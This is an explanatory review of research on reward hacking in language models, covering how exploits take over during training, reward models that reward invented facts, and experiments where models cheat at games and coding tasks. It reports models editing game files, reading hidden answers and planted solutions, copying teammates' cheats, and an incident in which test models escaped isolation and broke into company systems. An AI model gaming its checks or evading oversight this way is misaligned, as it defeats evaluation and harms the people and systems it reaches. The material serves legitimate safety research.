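The overtaking formula fits the more common words well. "Forgotten" started at odds of about 12 to 1 against and "midnight" at 63 to 1 against, and the log-odds of both rose by about 0.23 per step. The rarer words took longer than that rate predicts. "Ocean" and "copper" should have taken about 25 steps but took nearly twice as long, and "Tuesday" should have taken 28 but took at least three and a half times as long.

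Sampling explains at least part of the delay. With 128 stories per step, "midnight" initially appeared about twice in every step, while "Tuesday" appeared about once every five steps, leaving nothing to reinforce in the other four. Some words are also harder to work in. "Copper" fits a forest story as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, but the model had to tell a different kind of story to include "Tuesday", and the shares of nine other words the company was tracking changed by over five percentage points. The starting shares are rough. For the three rarest words, they match one, two and three stories out of 640, so another sample could easily have put those words in a different order.

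Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. The "Tuesday" run supports this down to a starting rate of about one attempt in 600, since nearly half of the stories included the word by step 100 and the share was still climbing. A hack at that starting rate is still 1,600 times as common as the copying exploit in the example above. Training cannot reinforce a hack that the model never samples, however steeply its use would have climbed once found.

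In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied programming exploits on a larger scale, with 325 training runs on Qwen 3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They recorded each run's takeover time, the step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. The starting hack rate did not determine the takeover time, and some models that hacked more at the outset took longer to reach it. Takeover times varied a great deal even between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to estimate the typical takeover time of five others with the same settings, the estimate was off by 24 percent on average.

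Sampling more attempts per problem could make a hack take over sooner, possibly because a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a rare hack. For example, a hack that occurs in 1 percent of attempts has a 15 percent chance of appearing in a group of 16 and a 47 percent chance in a group of 64. Developers who enlarge the groups to find more correct solutions will also find more exploits.

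In one of Deng and colleagues' two setups, the model could see a few example tests and earned full reward for passing just those. At the start, most of the attempts that passed only the example tests were ordinary wrong solutions that passed by chance. Deliberate hard-coding of the expected outputs was much rarer, but it eventually dominated over an ordinary training run. They do not test why, but the payoff formula suggests an explanation. Hard-coding passes the examples nearly every time, while a wrong solution passes only by luck, so hard-coding has a higher average reward. It also works on any problem with visible tests, unlike a lucky bug, which works on only one.

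### Two experiments that seem to disagree

If harder exploits only take longer to learn, developers who make exploits harder only delay reward hacking. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that suggests this is the case. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems with the correct answer in the prompt. In the easiest condition, the prompt gave the answer directly. In the others, the model had to work it out from a calculation with one, two or three stages, such as 3×3+3 for 12.

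With the direct hint, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each additional stage slowed learning, but all four conditions ended with an average reward close to 1.0. The extra stages made the exploit more work to execute, because the model had to do the calculation every time, but the reward did not penalize that work. A correct calculation earned 1, the same as a copied number, so the conditions differed only in their early success rate. Penalizing each step of reasoning might have changed the outcome. The exploit was easy to discover in every condition, since the prompt introduced the hint with the words "The correct answer is".

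Using the harder hints also left more evidence. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to check the trained model's reasoning for cheating. This monitor caught the use of complicated hints but missed the use of direct ones, because a model that has to calculate the hinted answer tends to write the calculation down. A hack that takes more work can therefore be easier to detect, even when the extra work does not stop the model from using it.

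*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a much less successful attempt to produce hacking. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checked whether the program worked. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular comment, and others were hard for the best open coding models of the time. Every problem description contained clues, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the verifier's flaw.

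The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations, including feedback after a first attempt, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier missed.

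The results are compatible, because the two experiments made different parts of the process difficult. Wang, Joshi and colleagues gave the model an exploit in every prompt and varied how much work it took to use. EleutherAI's models first had to notice a flaw and identify which of 26 kinds it was before they could use it. When told to look for exploits, the models tried them far more often at the start and then learned to hack, as the overtaking formula would predict. EleutherAI's budget also limited its training runs, so its results don't show whether the models would never have learned an exploit or just needed ten times as many steps.

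The exploits also differed in how well they carried over from one problem to the next. A model that learns to use the hint on one mathematics problem can use it on all the others. In EleutherAI's problems, a trick that fooled one verifier usually failed on the next, so only a general habit of looking for flaws would help across problems. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models do not readily pick up this habit, and tested this by fine-tuning several models on written examples of 13 exploit types and then giving them 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find them, each finding about 35 percent. When not told, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25 percent of the time, but Qwen tried less often and used one less than 5 percent of the time.

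The choice of model family cannot be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues also used Qwen 3 models, though smaller ones, and saw hacking take over. In each of their setups, all the problems shared a single loophole. In one, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program but did not show the function, so the model could write its own version and pass. An exploit that works on every problem earns reward from many problems at once, and this may matter more than which model finds it. This is a conjecture, because nobody has varied the number of loopholes while keeping the model and everything else fixed.

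In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on written exploits, without reinforcement learning, and measured how often it used exploit types that were not in the training set. These were rare at first, with two found in about 10,000 attempts. Four of the types, mostly the more complicated ones, did not appear until much later. In an early sample of 56 exploits, 62.5 percent contained no reasoning about exploiting anything, and the model's code fooled the verifier by accident. In a later sample of 192, this was true of only 17 percent. If reinforcement learning works the same way, it first finds exploits that a model can produce by accident, and complicated exploits may appear only after training on simpler ones has led the model to look for them.

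### When a reward model sets the prices

The exploits described so far fool a program that checks for a right answer. Reward models grade open-ended responses, and even a small, accidental feature of a response can slightly raise or lower its score. A policy can therefore increase its reward without making a dramatic discovery. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies adopt whatever features such a model scores too highly.

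They borrowed their vocabulary from economics, where rent-seeking means gaining income without producing anything of value. They treated the policy as a firm and the reward model as its regulator. The policies and reward models came from three families of small open models: Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. All the reward models learned from the same pool of preference data. The main reinforcement learning runs used Qwen and Llama in all four combinations of policy and reward model, three times each. They matched the two reward models so that both agreed with held-out preferences 79.8 percent of the time, which made it hard to attribute any difference in what the policies learned to one reward model being better than the other.

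To stand in for true quality, they averaged two much stronger reward models, which they call the gold reward. This is also a model's opinion and could have flaws of its own, but judges from an unrelated family agreed with it on about 86 percent of test pairs. They put all the scores on a common scale, with the standard deviation of the starting models' outputs as the unit, and defined

rent = proxy reward − gold reward

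and

capture index = 1 − (rise in gold reward / rise in proxy reward).

If training raised the proxy reward by 2 units and the gold reward by 1.2, the capture index would be 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4, meaning that 40 percent of the proxy gain does not reflect better true quality. An index of 0 means that all of the gain reflects better quality, and an index above 1 means that quality fell.

After 600 steps the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker Llama starting model, which left less real quality for training to gain. In one Qwen run the index was only 0.07 at step 50. The gold reward stopped rising around step 370 while the proxy reward kept rising, so almost all of the later gain was rent. The gold reward still ended at most 0.1 units below its peak. They credit the KL penalty for this,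 and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty did lose more quality than runs with stronger ones.

What the policies learned depended on the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues measured this by removing one feature at a time from the responses and scoring them again. When a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for 35 percent of the added rent. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4 percent and lists of external resources for about 5 percent. The formatting rent in the Qwen run was absent early in training and in the highest-scoring of many responses from the starting model, so the policy had learned it. Together, the removable features explained only 6 to 30 percent of the rent. Response length explained a further share, which partly overlaps with that of the other features.

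The largest differences appeared in two tests of factual honesty. One had questions about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist, so an honest answer is that the model can't verify them. The other had 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Model | Invents details about things that do not exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers factual questions correctly |
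|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward model | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward model | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither reward model could distinguish true statements from false ones. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained against it invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and policies trained against it left 67 to 98 percent of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

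Both models already invented details most of the time before training, so the Qwen reward model mainly strengthened an existing habit. The Llama reward model reversed it, making admissions of uncertainty the usual response when they had been uncommon. The KL formula shows how little the penalty did to prevent this. Among the trained Qwen policy's responses, the Llama reward model scored invention about half a unit below admitting uncertainty. With β = 0.005, a difference of 0.5 offsets a starting probability that is lower by a factor of exp(0.5/0.005), or e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty rules out almost nothing that the policy samples and the reward model prefers.

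One reward comparison does not fit this account. On the Llama model's original responses, the Llama reward model scored invention 0.56 units higher than honest uncertainty, yet training against it still cut invention from 95 to 30 percent. A comparison among the starting model's responses can miss a third kind of answer that scores higher than either. Here, that answer may have been elaborate advice on how to look something up. A developer who wants to predict what a policy will learn may therefore have to compare rewards again as its responses change.

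By contrast, reinforcement learning changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, only slightly, even though agreeing with the user carried a large rent of 0.37 to 1.37 units. Wang, Du and colleagues added a user's mistaken guess to each factual question and measured how much more often the model gave that wrong answer. The increase was 57 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for Llama before reinforcement learning, and it stayed within 9 points of those values afterwards. The later estimate for the Llama policy under the Llama reward model is very uncertain because that policy hardly ever committed to an answer.

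Sycophancy did not expand because training responds to differences in proxy reward, and the reward models scored sycophantic answers about the same as other answers, between 0.21 units lower and 0.18 higher. The rent came almost entirely from the gold reward, which was much lower for the wrong answers but was not used to train the policy. When proxy rewards are equal, the KL formula leaves the relative odds as they were in the starting model, so the existing sycophancy survived. Wang, Du and colleagues expect that it would grow under a reward model that scored agreement more highly, but they did not train one.

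Wang, Du and colleagues found less exploitation when reward models were trained on more preference data. They drew 64 responses per prompt from each starting model and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. As the number of preference pairs used to train the reward models rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000, the average capture index fell from 0.42 to 0.25 and then to 0.17. But this method can only exploit flaws that show up in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare response over hundreds of steps, so it might still find errors that this test missed in the reward models trained on more data.

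None of these runs included audits, which Wang, Du and colleagues tested separately, and all the policies and reward models had between one and two billion parameters. The researchers also looked for the same features in three series of public models with seven or eight billion parameters. In each series, formatting became more common by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed level during training on tasks with checkable answers. This agrees with the pricing account, but the developers changed many other things between stages. A larger policy might find exploits that a small one never samples, and a larger reward model might leave fewer exploits to find, so it is unclear from these results whether the capture index would rise or fall at the scale of current commercial models.

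## Do language models weigh costs when they decide whether to cheat?

A trained language model can reason about its options before it acts. Researchers can test whether it weighs costs by changing the cost of one option, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the model changes its choice.

In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues attached a penalty to the honest option and none to the exploit. The work came out of a two-week research sprint at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

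### Putting a price on honest play

In the main setup, a model plays tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins, against a program that plays perfectly. The model gains 10 points for a win and loses 1 for a draw or a loss. It can run commands on the computer that hosts the game, and the prompt tells it to study the game's code. The code keeps the board in an ordinary file, so the model can cheat by editing the file to show a win. It can instead give up a set number of points for a hint that reveals the best next move.

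Kroiz and colleagues wanted only the price to vary. Reading the code gave every model a chance to notice the exploit, and a practice game that it was bound to lose showed it how strong the opponent was. They then ran the official game 20 times at each price and calculated

hint-hack ratio = hint runs / (hint runs + cheating runs).

If a model both bought a hint and tried to cheat, the run was classified by whichever it did first. Runs with neither were excluded. For GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, the ratio of hints to cheating in tic-tac-toe fell roughly linearly as hints became more expensive. The same happened in chess against the Stockfish engine. In both games, Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat and GPT-5 the least. This ordering appeared only because the models had an honest way to win. When the researchers removed the hint from tic-tac-toe, hack rates were all close to either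 0 or 100 percent.

Charging 11 points per hint tests whether a model understands the scoring. Winning with one hint then yields 10 − 11 = −1, the same as losing, so a model trying to score points has no reason to buy one. The three models almost never did. Three smaller or older models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, often bought hints anyway, so their choices when hints took fewer points are poor evidence that they weighed the charge.

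A model that cared only about points would never buy a hint at any price, because editing the board wins 10 points for free. Kroiz and colleagues raise this puzzle themselves and suggest that the models may have a bias against cheating. The noisy-choice rule for comparing payoffs shows how one could measure it. Suppose that cheating carries a hidden cost of κ points, and that a single hint at price c is enough to win. Then

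ln(hint runs / cheating runs) = θ(κ − c),

and the model chooses each option equally often when c = κ. If that happened at a price of 4, the model would be behaving as though cheating cost it 4 points. The hidden cost could consist of reluctance to break rules, fear of detection or doubt that the edit would work, and the experiment cannot separate these.

One hint may not be enough to win, however, and a model that needs two at 7 points each finishes on −4 even if it wins. Kroiz and colleagues note that the first player can always force a win in this game, and GPT-5's reasoning summaries describe the opponent as moving first, so even perfect hints might not have been enough to win the official game. The researchers ended each run at the first hint, so no run tested whether hints would lead to a win. A model that gave hints a low chance of working would have cheated more at every penalty.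 The change in the share of hint runs as the penalty rises is therefore better evidence than the share at any one penalty. That share is also imprecise. If half of 20 runs are hint runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

The models also responded to how hard honest play looked. When the researchers let o3 and GPT-5 win the practice game against a deliberately weak opponent, both models cheated less in the official game and bought far fewer hints than they did after a loss. This is consistent with the models weighing costs, since a model that has just won has reason to expect honest play to work. But telling o3 in the prompt that it had won or lost made almost no difference, and telling GPT-5 had a weaker effect than the game itself.

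One finding about o3 fits less well. In many runs, o3 tried to read the opponent program's source code but got only an error, because the researchers had compiled the program. To measure the effect of this step, they restarted a run 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it. o3 cheated more often in the runs that included the failed inspection. In runs where o3 bought a hint, the influential step was starting the practice game without inspecting anything.

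A failed inspection changes no price and gives the model no information about how to cheat. But the restarted runs also kept the reasoning that had led to the inspection, and that reasoning, rather than the failed inspection, may have caused the cheating. In one run, o3 had just noted that it could afford a hint but would ideally avoid hints to maximise its score. The researchers examined only four o3 runs this way and found no such pattern in GPT-5.

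### Making the exploit harder to find

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of the exploit in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They built Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games with planted exploits, so that software can automatically record when a model uses one. In Wordle, for example, the model has to guess a secret five-letter word, and a file on the same machine contains the answer. The researchers hid this file at six levels of difficulty.

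| Level | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the starting folder, and the prompt gives its location |
| 1 | In the starting folder among decoys, so the model must list the files |
| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level |
| 4 | In a denser file system with more decoys |
| 5 | As in level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder |

Five models played 30 times at each level. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less often as the file became harder to reach. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer every time at level 0 and never at any other level.

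Cost probably doesn't explain this all-or-nothing response. Level 1 takes only one more command than level 0, and under the prompt's rules, file operations do not count as turns in the game. Qwen and Kimi probably didn't look for an answer unless the prompt mentioned one. They may also have taken a prompt that gives the answer's location as an invitation to use it, in which case level 0 partly measures obedience.

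The gradual declines are hard to interpret too, because a buried file takes more searching to find and more steps to open. Only the encryption at level 5 adds much work once the model has found the file. The results therefore mainly reflect how hard the file is to find, and they show that a little obscurity can stop some models completely and others only partly.

Roth and colleagues also tested 12 models on 21 games with four types of exploit. The average hack rates were:

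| Exploit | Average hack rate |
|---|---|
| Using a bug in the game's rules | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% |
| Reading a hidden answer | 12.7% |
| Inserting text into what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

Most of these figures are not comparable measures of the effort each exploit takes, because the exploits appeared in different games and a weak model can trigger a rule bug by accident. The two exploits against an opponent are easier to compare because they appeared in the same eight games, and the files they required were in the same folder, so they were about equally easy to find. Yet models read the opponent's instructions more than four times as often as they tried to manipulate the opponent. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60 percent of its runs and tried manipulation in 5.7 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were nearly equal, at 34.3 and 31.4 percent.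 Manipulation takes slightly more work and its benefit is less certain, but the overall gap could also reflect a stronger norm against it.

Whether a model notices an exploit can depend on details unrelated to the exploit's payoff. Kroiz and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of the possible exploits differed depending on whether it was told to read the game's code or to run the game's help command. *CheatBench*, a 2026 benchmark with ten task categories, found that earlier models differed in how they spotted opportunities to cheat and in how often they acted on them. A model can therefore have a low hack rate because it never noticed the exploit.

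Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted exploits in more realistic work. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to 89 programming and system administration tasks. Half of the first hacks occurred in the first quarter of a run, which suggests that agents often opened the folder while exploring, before exhausting the honest options.

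Removing an exploit can also show what a model would have done without it. The o3 agent that copied identifiers from a metadata file in Thaman's benchmark solved the same task honestly once it lost access to the file. Restricting file access, one of Thaman's hardening measures, by itself reduced hacking by 36.9 percent.

### Harder tasks and higher stakes

If models weigh costs, they should also cheat more when solving a task honestly becomes harder or slower. In several experiments, they did. Roth, Samanta and colleagues made Wordle harder by reducing the number of guesses from six to two, and made two other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games. Agents also hacked more on the terminal tasks that took longer to solve honestly.

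o3's hack rate rose from 11.8 percent on Thaman's standard tasks to 19.6 percent on the harder ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked on the standard tasks and hacked on 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the harder ones, respectively, although neither increase is statistically reliable by itself. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that agents cheated less on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts when they had larger datasets. The researchers attribute this to more data making it easier to find an honest signal.

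Models often describe their exploits as saving effort. Among Thaman's exploit runs with visible reasoning, 72 percent contained an explicit rationale. One model expected that checking a metadata folder would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs." Such remarks support the idea that models weigh effort when deciding whether to cheat, but written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision.

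The effect of longer tasks is less clear. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, with each step needing the previous step's output. Hack rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Some increase would occur even if length had no effect on the model's choices, because each step is another opportunity to cheat. A constant 1.7 percent chance per step adds up to about 8 percent over five steps, close to Thaman's average of 8.1 percent at that length.

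But a constant chance would not produce a jump. Thaman attributes the jump to the task design. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks on data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. The hidden check makes honest work less certain to succeed, but it also makes an exploit more likely to fail, so the payoff formula does not clearly predict more cheating. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so the curve for any one model is rough.

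The most extreme case comes from outside these planned experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's July 2026 test of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult security tasks. The models, mainly an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A main cause was their search for solutions to the assigned tasks.

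The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The payoff formula would predict this, because an elaborate exploit can look worthwhile when honest work has almost no chance of success. But time may explain part of the difference, since an agent that is stuck keeps working and has longer to find an exploit than one that solves its task and can stop. OpenAI reports that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were responsible for most of the activity.

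If the agents were weighing costs, they weighed them badly. Most already had the answer they needed, but they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of further intrusion did not improve their scores. Some agents read the same message board and refused to take part, even though they faced the same evaluation.

Raising the stakes changed the hack rate only slightly in controlled tests by Roth, Samanta and colleagues. In the payoff formula, a larger reward for passing (R) makes a reliable exploit more attractive. Doubling the reward in the coding example would widen tampering's lead over honest work from 0.45 to 0.85. The tests had three conditions: models were told only to win, that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that another model would replace them if they failed. The Claude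 and Gemini models hacked less under the stronger threats. The models may not have believed the threats, or the threats may have made them more cautious. Either way, the stated reward did not affect their choices as R does in the formula.

### Did the models think cheating was allowed?

A model that edits a game file may have decided that cheating is worth it, or that editing files is part of the game. In its reasoning summaries, GPT-5 often noted that an exploit felt wrong but that the instructions did not forbid it, and it sometimes considered whether finding the exploit was the real puzzle. Kroiz and colleagues restarted one run 200 times from the point where GPT-5 had lost the practice game, and the model cheated in 43 of the restarts. It did not cheat clearly less often when it expressed ethical concerns, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

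Instructions can make clear whether an exploit is allowed without changing how much work it takes. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni repeated their terminal tasks with increasingly specific warnings. The readme file in the planted folder described the contents but did not tell agents to stay out, so without a warning it was unclear whether they were allowed to open the folder. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model opened the planted solution or tests.

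| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "Avoid an information leak" | "Do not open solutions or tests" | "Do not read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 60 | 52 | 7 | 16 |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. For four of the five models, a general warning cut hacking roughly in half and a slightly more specific one nearly eliminated it. In every column, the exploit took the same effort and passing the tests earned the same reward. A warning could still affect a cost calculation by suggesting that someone is watching, but the simpler explanation is that many agents had not regarded the folder as forbidden. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had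 read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it, which an agent trying to avoid detection would be unlikely to do.

Ambiguous instructions do not explain all of the cheating. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more after the two vaguer warnings than with no warning, and it still opened the folder in 16 percent of runs after an explicit ban. In one trace, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction banned reading the files but not running them. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt about producing valid work reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points, from a base rate above 50 percent.

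In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied permission among agents that can see each other's work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions banned special-casing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore broken a clear rule.

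When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. When one extra sentence told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid favors the explanation that the agent treats acceptance as permission, but also suggests that the agent learns a method from the teammate's code. A third possibility is that the agent learns from acceptance what the system rewards. If the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, cheating succeeds and correct work fails. All three explanations predict more cheating after an accepted example, so the rejected examples are more useful for telling them apart.

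Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, which an agent that cared only about acceptance would have no reason to do. When an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. Because rejection is the opposite of permission, these results support the idea that the example supplies a method.

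Knowing how to cheat has a limited effect by itself, however. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, cheating rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Clarifying what the designers wanted also reduced copying, though more in some models than in others. A note admitting that the test was faulty lowered it from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna. The accepted example probably influences models in several of these ways at once, and the relative strength of each seems to depend on the model.

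Cheating can also spread without any labels. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the other agents. Cheating spread on only one of the two programming problems, where the share of cheating agents grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

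### Habit

Roth, Samanta and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games. The models often took several games to find the hidden answer, but after the first hack they almost always hacked again, a pattern the researchers call "addictive."

A model that weighed costs would do the same, because it has to discover the hack only once. Differences in willingness to cheat also affect the comparison, because a model in a run that already contains a hack is more likely to have been inclined to cheat from the start.

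Vaid's experiments separate these explanations somewhat better. After a first problem, agents received a second one with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. If knowing the method were enough, the gap should have been larger among agents that received the notes. Something in the conversation seems to matter, perhaps the agent's own earlier cheating, but the notes may have left out useful details.

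Habits can also come from training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They tested the models in eight settings, including customer service, sales and programming. Training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent elsewhere, which is consistent with models having learned the behaviour from training that included many programming problems.

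Thaman found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on written examples hacked in 0.6 percent of attempts, and the one trained by reinforcement learning hacked in 13.9 percent. But reinforcement learning also makes models more capable, so some of these increases may come from models getting better at finding and carrying out exploits. OpenAI has more direct evidence from its research model. During one of the model's training runs, attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more frequent, and the training reinforced them.

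Some cheating by language models is closer to a reflex than to a deliberate calculation. If cheating came mainly from calculation, the amount of reasoning should greatly affect how often models cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared gamed their tasks more at high than at low reasoning effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. More reasoning also reduced gaming in at least one setting for every model, and the two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

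### Differences between models

When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases, while nearly all GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated in the same situation. Any current coding model can easily return one expected value for one test, so execution cost cannot explain the difference. Vaid suggests that alignment training may be part of the reason. In the hint experiment's terms, Claude Opus 5.5 would have a very high hidden cost of cheating.

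However, that cost varies across settings, even for the same model or developer. Claude models had the lowest cheating rates in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight settings and in Thaman's benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest of the seven agents in *BAITBENCH*, at 76.1 percent. In TextArena, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer but exploited rule bugs in 28 percent of its runs. *CheatBench* also found that the framing of the task, the agent's permissions, the grader's behaviour and the surrounding software all affect how much cheating a test measures.

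Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro from the hint experiment, all 13 models in Thaman's benchmark and the five models in the Wordle experiment. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested models from mid-2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's study is newer still. The tests of newer models mostly vary instructions and social cues, so the evidence that models respond smoothly to an explicit cost still comes from the older ones.

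Two recent studies gave models programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that no honest program can pass, and got results that seem to conflict. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested four models, including Claude Opus 5, and each hacked between 78 and 100 percent of the tasks. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 hacked none. The newer model may have stronger norms, but Vaid's agents also had an explicit ban on special-casing and an approved way to report an impossible task. Running both models with both sets of instructions would show how much the model and the instructions each contributed.

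## Does a higher chance of being caught deter more than a larger penalty?

A developer can make hacking less attractive by checking more attempts or by penalising each confirmed hack more heavily. Extra checks take human time or computation, while raising the penalty in training only requires changing a number in the reward code. If both deter equally well, the developer can save the most time and computation by checking rarely and punishing severely.

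### Becker's model

The argument goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. The economist Gary Becker set aside theories about criminal psychology and assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time in other ways. Suppose an offence brings a gain of g, and the offender pays a fine F with probability p. A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, offends when

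g > pF.

Deterrence depends only on pF, the chance of being caught times the fine, so a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5 deters as much as a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that if the government cannot change the probability of detection, the best fine is the harm divided by that probability, because the expected fine then equals the harm. If it can change both, the fine should be as high as possible. With any lower fine, the government could raise the fine, cut inspections in proportion and deter just as many people for less money. It should also tolerate some offences whose harm only slightly exceeds the offender's gain, because the inspections needed to prevent them would cost more than preventing them is worth.

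Becker thought this might explain why governments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts harshly but caught few offenders. *Whom Should We Punish, and How?* (Hylton, 2018) quotes his point that catching more of them would have required more policemen, judges and juries.

The coding agent from the worked example shows why it is tempting to raise the fine instead of checking more often. Tampering with the scoring script had a payoff of 0.75, and honest work had a payoff of 0.30. An agent whose hack is confirmed loses the reward of 1 and incurs a fine F, so honest work becomes the better choice once p(1 + F) exceeds 0.55, where p is the detection rate. The fine must exceed 4.5 at the original detection rate of 10 percent, and 54 at a rate of 1 percent. At the original rate, a fine slightly above 5 would make honest work better than all three exploits without any extra checks.

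### Why the trade can fail

Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally believed that the probability of conviction affects crime more than the punishment does. The model can fit this belief if offenders are not risk-neutral. Suppose the pain of a fine grows with its square root. A 20 percent chance of a fine of 5 then has an expected pain of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50. Polinsky and Shavell think prison may work this way, because the first years may be the worst and offenders may care little about years far in the future.

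By contrast, a rare severe fine deters risk-averse offenders more than a frequent small one. The maximum fine may still be a bad choice, because it imposes a heavy risk on people who offend anyway, and Polinsky and Shavell count that risk as a loss in social welfare. This objection is weaker in training, where developers do not normally count a learner's exposure to risk as a loss.

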